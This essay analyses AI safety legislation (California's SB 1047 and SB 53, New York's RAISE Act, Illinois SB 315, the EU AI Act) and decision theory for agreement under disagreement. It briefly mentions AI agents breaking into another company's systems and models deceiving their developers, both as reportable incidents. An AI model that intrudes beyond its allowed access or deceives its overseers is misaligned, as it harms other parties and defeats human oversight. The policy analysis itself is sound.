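In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for not considering where people used a system or whether it made important decisions. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

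Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state has no way to enforce limits on how people use a model once a developer has built it unsafely. Wiener said companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

Newsom then asked three academics, including Li, who had opposed the bill, to lead a working group on frontier models. Reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Narayanan. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and recommends more transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

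SB 53 did not fix the flaw that Newsom had emphasised. It still covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where people use them. It also reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers of dangerous models escape most of the law. Newsom could answer that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, because a company it wrongly covers only has to publish some documents. That defence is reasonable, but it suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more to his decision than the accuracy of the threshold.

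The call for evidence also changed the content of California's law more than its timing. SB 53, which replaced SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of SB 1047's duties would have applied earlier, but its yearly audits and largest fines would have started that same day. SB 53 includes neither the audits nor fines that large.

### What California dropped

The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

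| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, plus some heavily fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Companies | Every developer of a covered model | Main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Before training, adopt a plan good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan describing the company's own approach |
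| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully before training begins | No duty |
| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report with summaries of risk assessments |
| Internal use | No use beyond training and testing if there is the same unreasonable risk | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit, but disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
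| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Cloud providers | Check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who handle serious safety risks |
| Updating thresholds | A state agency changes the compute thresholds, with a new board's approval | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
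| Fines | For violations causing harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

The biggest change is that SB 53 lets the company set its own standard. Under SB 1047, a company could have fully followed its own safety plan and still broken the law because the plan was inadequate or the model was too dangerous to release. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for failing to publish its plan, failing to follow it or misleading people about it, but not for choosing a weak plan.

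SB 53's fines are also much smaller. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached $10 million for the cheapest covered model and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. But the state can impose it when nobody has suffered harm, whereas SB 1047's percentage fines required harm or an imminent threat.

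Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the attorney general's power to update which developers the bill would cover.

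Few of these cuts have much to do with a technical dispute. Doubts about whether anyone can audit an AI company competently are a reason to delay audits, but the bill had already delayed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's earlier analysis. No finding about AI capabilities could show that the right maximum fine is $1 million rather than $10 million, or that contractors deserve less protection than employees. These look like ordinary concessions to the companies and trade groups that would have borne the costs.

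The concessions hardly changed the vote. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Several trade associations still opposed SB 53 or demanded further amendments, although the committee notes that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. SB 53, the lighter bill, won the governor's signature and Anthropic's support. Anthropic said the bill would turn into law what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a law changes little at first but makes it harder for a company to drop its safety practices when competition gets tougher.

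There is also a good argument for disclosure itself. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else, and officials need some of that knowledge to write better rules. People who disagree about how dangerous the models are can still all want to find out.

However, SB 53 requires developers to report only critical incidents, which are those that kill or injure someone, cause harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If AI agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. SB 1047 would also have covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the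 risk of critical harm. Under that bill, the state would probably have learned of more near misses, which are the evidence that people in this debate most lack.

### Both sides cited the same report

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 each claimed the working group's backing. Anthropic told legislators that the bill put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In a joint letter demanding amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, which could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

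Both were right about the passages they chose. The report favours disclosure and advises against the usual measures of company size. But it also recommends outside evaluation, which the legislature had just cut from the bill. The trade associations used the report to argue that SB 53 covered too few companies, but they also asked for less frequent reporting and 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which would have made the bill less demanding. The report was easy to use selectively because it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation".

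Wiener's office had also cited experts selectively for SB 1047. Its statement on the California State Senate website mentioned a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted research to give more priority to safety. A researcher could want that and still think requiring a shutdown capability is a mistake. Expert opinion about a danger is often weak evidence about a particular measure, because it doesn't cover the measure's costs and side effects.

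### How one model can change the debate

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, opposed SB 1047 and later supported SB 53. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he says he had expected models to create new biological and cyber risks but was not confident enough about when or how. He thought the models of the time could not reflect on their work and correct their mistakes well enough to justify the burden of a new law, and he publicly promised to change his position if they became able to. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047. After using it for a few weeks, Ball concluded that this was the advance he had described.

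People in this debate rarely say in advance what would change their minds and then act on it, as Ball did. But o1 alone may not have been enough to change his position, because the bill changed too. He came to support a law that mostly requires disclosure, and he does not say whether he would now accept SB 1047's audits and limits on release.

Ball also argues that SB 1047 would have written into law a compute threshold that was out of date before the veto. He overstates how fixed the threshold was, since a state agency would have updated it every year from 2027. SB 53's threshold is harder to change, although Newsom had called for adaptability, because the law's annual review can only recommend that the legislature change it. But o1 did expose a weakness in counting computation. Reasoning models gain ability from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each problem. SB 53 counts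 the computation used in reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses when it answers.

Disappointing models can push the debate the other way. In August 2025, after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 a smaller advance than they had expected, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. The following month, California's legislature still passed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety plans. The case for such a law depends less on AGI arriving soon than the case for a law that can block a release, so one disappointing model weakens it less.

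### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which also required a safety plan and reports of serious incidents. The Assembly committee in California noted that the version passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

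Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Both states therefore cut their highest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. This was a bargain over the size of the penalties, and disagreement about AI timelines does not explain it.

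In 2026 Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires the yearly independent audit that California had dropped. The science of testing AI was still immature, as evaluators' complaints that year show. Illinois required audits despite these unreliable methods, so immature methods cannot have been a decisive obstacle to auditing in 2025. An auditor doesn't need to know how well a company's tests predict a catastrophe to check whether the company ran them as promised.

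### Europe's threshold and its delay

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore faces extra duties in Europe but does not count as a frontier model in California. Neither threshold marks a known point at which models become dangerous.

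The EU relies less on its threshold, though. In a passage the committee quotes, Bommasani and colleagues point out that European regulators can also consider a model's test results, the size of its training data or its reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert them to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This partly answers Newsom's objection about small models, but it leaves developers less certain in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

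The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. These rules were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

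When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. This was a real difficulty, since a company cannot easily design a product to meet an unfinished standard. But dozens of large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause that July, and the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut costs for business. Governments could also have kept the original dates and offered temporary guidance, though this would have left companies with more uncertainty.

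Disagreement about the future of AI played little part in the delay. The EU postponed duties that concern hiring, credit and other present uses of AI, which don't depend on a timeline for AGI. It left in place its duties for the most powerful models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. Experts disagree most about those models, so the EU would more likely have postponed those duties if disagreement had caused the delay. The delay was technical in the sense that the standards were late, which gave companies that wanted relief a stronger argument.

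### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Bommasani quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by 96 experts, which found broad agreement that governments should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is.

The test rules out some bad arguments on both sides. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating information about a virus that anyone can find in a library book, however alarming its answer looks. But a model may also help people combine public information, correct their mistakes or carry out a plan, so showing that the information was already public does not prove that the model is harmless. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or reliably stop people from removing the safeguards.

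One source of disagreement is the baseline for judging what harm a model adds. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere, but they define "elsewhere" differently. SB 1047 counted any source other than a model the bill covered, including smaller AI models. SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source that is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

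This difference matters over a series of releases. Suppose ten open-weight models appear one after another, and each raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If regulators compare each model with the one before it, every model stays under a limit of 0.2 points, yet together they raise the chance by one percentage point. If regulators instead compare the risk after each release with the risk in a world without such models, the third model exceeds the limit. Both methods measure marginal risk correctly, but developers can object that regulators using the second would blame them for risks that others have already created and that blocking their model would not remove.

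The evidence is also weak. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain protocols for making them within an hour. The students all had chatbots, so the exercise cannot show how far they would have got with a search engine. They also didn't try to make a pathogen, a step at which a person without training might fail. A better experiment would randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot and compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks.

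Even a good experiment would not settle how much added risk is too much. SB 1047 would have left that question first to the developer and later to a court. According to the campaign's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a company could release a covered model openly if it tested the model and reasonably judged it safe enough. The word "reasonably" was important because it would have let a court judge how careful the company had been without knowing the exact size of the risk.

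### How much evidence should come first?

These disputes all raise the question of how much evidence a government needs before it acts. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma", in a passage the Assembly committee quotes. If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave them unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

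Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, several of them from the working group, argued in *Science* in 2025 that governments should base AI policy on scientific evidence without waiting until people have been hurt. Their definition of evidence includes simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave and the history of other industries, because AI testing is too new to supply anything like the clinical trials that guide medicine. They also want policies that produce more evidence, such as reporting duties and protection for outside researchers.

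In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding too much of it makes governments neglect some risks altogether. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, so if governments wait for proof before regulating them, the companies can influence when that proof appears. Casper and his co-authors conclude that governments should first adopt rules that help people find and study the risks.

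Both groups want to start with rules that generate evidence, but they find it harder to agree on whether a government should also impose controls in the meantime. Ball is cautious because rules are hard to undo, and an early law can lock in the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that early choices last, citing the design of the early internet, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion, that governments should consider safety early. A reader commenting on Ball's essay similarly asks whether waiting could also do harm, because sensible rules may become harder to pass as the politics of AI becomes more heated.

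The two sides need to compare the expected costs of acting now and of waiting. Suppose a danger is real with probability *q*, and one more year of research would settle whether it is. If it is real and there is no rule, a catastrophe costing *L* would happen that year with probability *h*. A rule would prevent it, at a cost of *C* for the year. If the danger turns out not to be real, the legislature may be slow to repeal the rule, which would then cost a further *K*. Acting now is better when *qhL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *q*)*K*.

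If *q* is 10%, *L* is $100 billion, *C* is $20 million and *K* is $200 million, acting now is worthwhile when *h* is above 2%. Someone who expects dangerous systems very soon might put *h* at 5% and want the rule, while someone with a longer timeline might put it at 0.5% and prefer to wait. But if the rule expires automatically after a year, *K* falls to zero and the threshold drops to 0.2%, so both would support it even though their estimates of *h* still differ by a factor of ten. These numbers are invented, and real research rarely settles a question in a year, but the example shows why adding an expiry date can sometimes do more to produce agreement than another study.

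The calculation also shows that a year of delay is useful only if someone collects the evidence needed for an answer. If companies keep the relevant facts secret, the government takes the same risk and knows no more at the end. Newsom's working group did produce recommendations, but it mostly reviewed existing research, and experts still disagreed about catastrophic risk afterward.

A demand for consensus could be even harder to meet than a demand for evidence. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should organise efforts to reach scientific consensus on narrow questions, such as which tests are reliable. He acknowledges the criticism, made of similar work on climate change, that experts seeking consensus tend to focus on expected outcomes and may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a government that acts only where experts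 agree will tend to regulate familiar harms first, even if the less certain ones would be far worse.

From January 2027, California's disclosure rules require its Office of Emergency Services to publish yearly summaries of the critical incidents it has reviewed, and its Department of Technology to recommend whether to change the thresholds. If the first summary contains few incidents, people who think the danger is exaggerated may cite it as support, but others can answer that the law does not require companies to report most near misses.

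## When can people who disagree about the facts agree on a measure?

California's legislators passed SB 53 while experts still disagreed about how dangerous AI is. This is common, since courts and parliaments regularly reach decisions that their members would justify in different ways. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this practice in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995).

### Agreement without shared reasons

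People reach an incompletely theorized agreement when they agree on a measure or principle but not on the reasons for it. Sunstein developed the idea from the way judges work. They agree on the result of a case and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and go no deeper than the case requires. Three judges might all order a seller who lied about a car to refund the buyer, although one cares most about economic efficiency, another about individual rights and the third about precedent. When judges disagree about an abstract principle, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

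Negotiators often start with principles, because broad principles are easy to sign. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, accepts that agreements on principles and agreements on particular practices are both useful. People who agree on a phrase like "freedom of speech" can write a constitution together, and people who agree on particular practices can then live under it. A shared priority in AI policy is closer to an agreement on principles, and a measure is closer to an agreement on practices. Agreeing on one does not guarantee agreeing on the other. Companies and civil-liberties groups both want independent testing but disagree about what to test for. Two people who cannot agree on whether AI threatens humanity may still both think that a developer should report a serious incident within 15 days.

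The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus". He argued that people with incompatible religious and moral doctrines could share principles of justice if each found grounds for them within their own doctrine, as a Catholic and an atheist might both find reasons to support religious freedom. His consensus covers a society's basic principles, and he wanted people to keep to it on moral grounds, even if they became strong enough to ignore it. Sunstein's agreements can be much more modest, since they may cover a single case and the parties may accept them for convenience and abandon them later. That is enough for a reporting deadline, but a permanent international regime for AI may need something closer to Rawls's consensus. A government that gained a clear lead would need some reason to keep to the rules.

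### Near-term and long-term concerns

Sunstein's idea seemed to apply to a long-running quarrel among AI researchers. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing AI and its immediate successors, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on AI that might one day transform the world. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence distracted from the discrimination that existing systems already caused. Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

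Baum points out that, ironically, the principle that all lives count equally leads presentists to oppose software biased against Black defendants but leads some futurists to give such problems little attention, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

Much of the dispute between near-term and long-term AI priorities is about things other than timelines. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) find four separate questions behind the two labels: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. Neither label fits someone who studies today's systems because of their very long-term effects, such as the possibility that data-hungry products might permanently change what people expect to keep private.

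The same paper describes an exchange in which the labels led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. A perfect forecast would therefore not have ended the dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone think it was more about whether working on the problem now was important and likely to help.

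The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are also less accurate now, because a "long-term" concern may become real before governments have dealt with a "near-term" one. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and the EU will not apply its rules on hiring software until December of that year.

Baum suggested that people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI work together on whatever serves both, such as persuading more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work. In 2021, researchers in AI policy proposed that the two groups form incompletely theorized agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the disagreement behind it looks intractable. A disagreement could be intractable because nobody can settle it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. Their candidates for agreement included norms for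 publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and protection against disinformation. For example, a rule against fake videos might win support both from someone who wants to stop them before the next election and from someone who wants a public that can still reason together in a later crisis.

They also conceded several weaknesses. Since nobody has examined where the two sets of reasons diverge, the agreement may break down without warning when AI or its effects change. It is also a stopgap, and settling on one measure early may cut short a discussion that would have led both parties to a better one. The worst outcome is an agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which stops people from discussing their differences without giving them a rule to follow. Proposing such an agreement also assumes that the matter is urgent. Someone with long timelines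 may think there is time to argue about principles first, so the disagreement about timelines can become a dispute about whether to bargain at all.

The proposal is more convincing about why the two communities should look for common measures than about when they will find one. It also concerns researchers who mostly want AI to benefit society, and they are an easier case than companies that would have to pay for a measure. Comparing what each measure costs with what each person expects it to prevent helps predict which measures people will agree on.

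### The break-even rule

The simple cost-benefit test, which compares a law's cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent, needs one addition, because most measures prevent only part of a harm. If a measure costing *C* removes a share *e* of a harm that has probability *p* and would cost *L*, it saves *peL* on average and is worth taking when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. People who accept the same *C*, *e* and *L* will agree about the measure whenever their estimates of *p* are all above or all below it, however far apart those estimates are.

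In an illustrative example, a harm would cost $20 billion. Ana puts its probability at 0.2 and Ben puts it at 0.5. A testing rule would cost $400 million and remove 20% of the harm, so it breaks even at a probability of 0.4/(0.2 × 20), or 0.1. Both estimates are above that, so Ana and Ben both support the rule. A strict licensing scheme would remove 80% of the harm but cost $5.6 billion, so it breaks even at 0.35. Ana rejects licensing because she expects it to save only $3.2 billion. Ben expects it to save $8 billion and prefers it to testing, but he would still take testing over nothing, so the two can agree on testing.

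The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows which measures each of them would prefer to doing nothing.

| Illustrative assumptions | Break-even for testing | Break-even for licensing | Ana (*p* = 0.2) accepts | Ben (*p* = 0.5) accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.10 | 0.35 | Testing only | Both |
| The harm would cost $40 billion | 0.05 | 0.175 | Both | Both |
| The harm would cost $8 billion | 0.25 | 0.875 | Neither | Testing only |
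| Each measure works a third as well | 0.30 | 1.05 | Neither | Testing only |

Ana and Ben's disagreement about *p* matters only for a measure whose break-even point falls between 0.2 and 0.5. At the starting figures, a study that narrowed the gap between their estimates could settle the argument about licensing, but it would be a waste of money if testing were the only proposal. If the harm cost $40 billion, they wouldn't need the study for either measure.

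People can also disagree about a cheap measure because some doubt that it works. If testing works only a third as well as Ana had hoped, she stops supporting it, even though her view of the danger hasn't changed. Better tests would restore her support for testing, but no improvement in effectiveness would lead her to support licensing, because even a scheme that removed all of the harm for $5.6 billion would have a break-even point of 0.28, which is higher than her estimate of the probability.

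Timing also matters, because a measure can prevent only the harm that would come after it is ready. If a share *f* of the danger lies beyond that date, the break-even point rises to *C*/(*feL*). Suppose the testing rule takes three years to set up. Ana expects slow progress and thinks 90% of the danger lies more than three years away, so her break-even point is 0.11 and she still supports the rule. Ben expects fast progress and thinks only 15% of the danger lies that far off, so his break-even point is 0.67, which is higher than his *p*. Although he is more worried than Ana, he now opposes the rule because it would come too late. Disagreement about dates hardly matters for a report that companies could start filing next month, but it can determine whether people support a new inspectorate or a treaty.

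In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a much wider gap than the one between Ana and Ben. Valuing the loss at $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output, is surely far too low for an existential catastrophe. Even at that value, the rule implies that the sceptics should pay up to $12 billion for a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, and the worried group up to $2 trillion. They would disagree about a measure costing between those amounts, but a great deal of testing and reporting costs less than $12 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate *p* well enough for this calculation. That is a serious objection to using the rule to find the right policy, but a weaker one to using it to work out what people with stated estimates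 should be willing to accept.

Governments do use sums like this. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), gives an example from New Orleans, where protecting the city against the strongest class of hurricane would cost about $20 billion. The benefit depends partly on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The protection is worth $1.3 billion at a rate of 7% a year and $6 billion at 3%, so neither rate justifies building it. But if climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, the benefit rises to $2.4 billion at 7% and $23 billion at 3%. Evidence that floods will become this much more likely could therefore reverse the decision of someone who uses the 3% rate, but not of someone who uses 7%. The choice of rate is largely an ethical judgement about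 the future.

So far, everyone has counted the same costs and losses, but a company may pay the whole cost of a measure and suffer only part of the harm it prevents. If Ana ran a company that would bear a tenth of the $20 billion loss, her break-even point for testing would rise from 0.1 to 1, so she would gain nothing from the rule even if the harm were certain. She and a regulator could agree on every fact and still disagree about the rule. Changing who pays, for example through legal liability, would help here, but further research on *p* would not.

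### Agreeing on decisions before assumptions

The break-even rule still requires everyone to estimate a probability. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, helped develop an alternative called robust decision-making for cases where people cannot agree on probabilities, or even on how the system works. A robust measure does acceptably well under every forecast the parties hold, even if it is not the best under any of them.

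Kalra, Lempert and colleagues recommend that analysts test every option under everyone's assumptions before asking people to agree on what to do. Planners normally agree on their assumptions first and then choose the option that does best under them. This invites deadlock, because people can see which assumptions favour which option and will press for the ones that suit them. Even without a rainfall forecast, a farmer might choose a crop that gives a steady yield in wet and dry years over one that yields more in normal weather but fails otherwise. A farmer with good crop insurance might sensibly gamble on the second crop.

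In their longer example, an imaginary government has to manage a forest above farmland. Four experts give it different forecasts of rainfall and timber demand. Analysts score three plans under each forecast, from −4 to 4. Plan 1 is the best if the future resembles the past, but if rainfall and timber demand both rise, it scores −2 and Plan 2 scores 3. The difference of 5 is Plan 1's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best choice for that future. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1. The government can drop Plan 1 without deciding which expert is right or asking any of them to concede.

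Some kinds of decision tend to do well in this exercise. Kalra and colleagues list measures that help in almost any future, such as repairing leaking water pipes, and measures that are easy to reverse. They also recommend short-lived investments and cheap safety margins. In 2008 Copenhagen planned its drains for 70% more runoff than it had at the time, because fitting a large pipe is much cheaper than replacing a small one. Some AI policy measures are easy to reverse, such as a rule that expires after a year or a developer's decision to hold back a model's weights. Publishing the weights is harder to reverse, just as a city can lift a ban on building in a flood plain more easily than it can move a neighbourhood. Waiting still has drawbacks, and Kalra and colleagues do not say that the city should always forbid the building.

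Sometimes no option does acceptably well under every forecast. In another illustrative case, AI progress may be fast or slow. Doing nothing leads to a loss of 100 if progress is fast and no loss if it is slow. Testing leads to losses of 55 and 2, respectively. Halting development leads to losses of 10 and 50, because people go without useful technology. If the parties will tolerate a loss of at most 20, every option fails under one of the forecasts. Testing has the lowest maximum regret, at 45, compared with 50 for a halt and 90 for doing nothing. But a person who expects fast progress still expects testing to lead to a loss of 55, and is unlikely to accept that just because testing has the lowest maximum regret.

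At this point the parties have to argue about likelihood again. In the World Bank paper's account, they ask whether the conditions in which an option fails are likely enough to justify choosing another. This question is narrower than "when will AGI arrive?" and probably more useful, but people with different timelines will answer it differently.

People who disagree about the facts may also disagree about which futures to examine. Someone who thinks superintelligence is incoherent will object to a scenario that includes it, but leaving it out would decide the matter against the other side before the analysis began. Averaging the regrets raises a similar problem because it requires a judgement about how likely each future is. In the forest example, Plan 3 has the lowest average regret only if the government treats the four forecasts as equally likely.

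### When agreement is spurious

Sunstein sees value in agreement between people whose reasons differ. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that such agreement may carry no moral weight. He challenges the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

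Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and end a way of life they see as backward, which they would welcome. The others value their customs and expect the bridge to leave them intact while adding a little convenience, because they think the country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Mongin argues that an international organisation ready to pay for the bridge should not treat the unanimous vote as a reason to build it, because whatever happens, one of the groups will get the opposite of what it wanted.

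*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an even starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability *w* expects *w* − 5(1 − *w*) from the duel, which is positive only if *w* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They agree to fight because their opposite preferences and contradictory beliefs cancel out, which is called *spurious unanimity*.

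This does not take an exotic situation. Suppose a choice leads to outcome *x* if some event happens and to outcome *y* if it does not, while the alternative does the reverse. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the advantage of the first choice is

[P(event) − P(no event)] × [U(*x*) − U(*y*)],

where P is the person's probability and U is the value they put on an outcome. If one person thinks the event likely and prefers *x*, both brackets are positive. If another thinks it unlikely and prefers *y*, both are negative, and the product is positive again. Mongin shows that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, cases like this exist whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

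Mongin calls any agreement spurious when the reasons behind it differ. Taken at face value, that counts against every incompletely theorized agreement. But he and Sunstein conflict less than this suggests, because they ask different questions. Mongin asks whether an impartial observer should conclude from the agreement that the choice is good for society, while Sunstein asks how divided people manage to act together and keep the peace.

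*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a better way to separate harmless agreements from suspect ones. It accepts that people may trade because their tastes differ, since tastes cannot be wrong. But when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore requires not only that everyone favor the choice, but also that some single belief would make it attractive to everyone if they all held it.

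Ana and Ben pass this test when they support the testing rule, because both would want it at any shared probability above 0.1. Two people also pass if they support a rule against disinformation, one for the sake of the next election and the other for the sake of a future crisis, since the rule could serve both purposes. The duellists fail because one needs the first man's chance of winning to be above 5/6, while the other needs it to be below 1/6. People whose support for a measure rises with the danger can always pass, because they could all adopt the highest estimate among them. People can fail the test when one supports a measure because the danger is large and another supports it because the danger is small.

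In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues propose respecting unanimity only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society's beliefs and values must then each be a weighted combination of its members' beliefs and values. If each duellist is 90% sure of winning and both count equally, society gives each man a 50% chance. It values either man's victory at −2, the average of the winner's 1 and the loser's −5, so it prefers no duel even though both men want one.

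Combining beliefs in this way can go wrong if people have private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the 2004 condition may commit society to a choice that everyone would reject if they pooled what they knew. In an example of Mongin's, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then says that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say so, since a person with a black ball would expect a total of zero. An observer who hears both answers can therefore work out that the total is two, which is even. Both people were wrong, though they reasoned well from what they had seen. Evaluators who examine different companies under secrecy agreements could make the same kind of mistake, so how much weight their agreement deserves depends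 on what each of them has seen.

### Two supporters of compulsory testing

Compulsory testing of AI models can attract this kind of support. A campaigner might expect the tests to prove that the models are dangerous and lead to limits on their release, while an executive expects them to show that the models are safe and calm the public. If, again for illustration, each values a favourable result at 1, an unfavourable one at −2 and no testing at 0, the campaigner wants testing when the chance that a model fails is above two thirds, and the executive wants it when that chance is below one third. The campaigner thinks the chance is 90% and the executive thinks it is 10%, so they sign a joint letter supporting the law.

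No shared estimate could justify testing to both of them, so their agreement is a bet, like the duel, and one result either way is enough to end it. Suppose the first model fails, and both take this as evidence that multiplies the odds of the next failure by eight. The campaigner's estimate rises to almost 99%. The executive's odds go from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, which is well above one third. The executive now has a reason to want the tests stopped, and the easiest public argument is that the test was unfair. If the first model had passed, the campaigner would have been in the same position, because their estimate would have been 53% and they need at least 67%.

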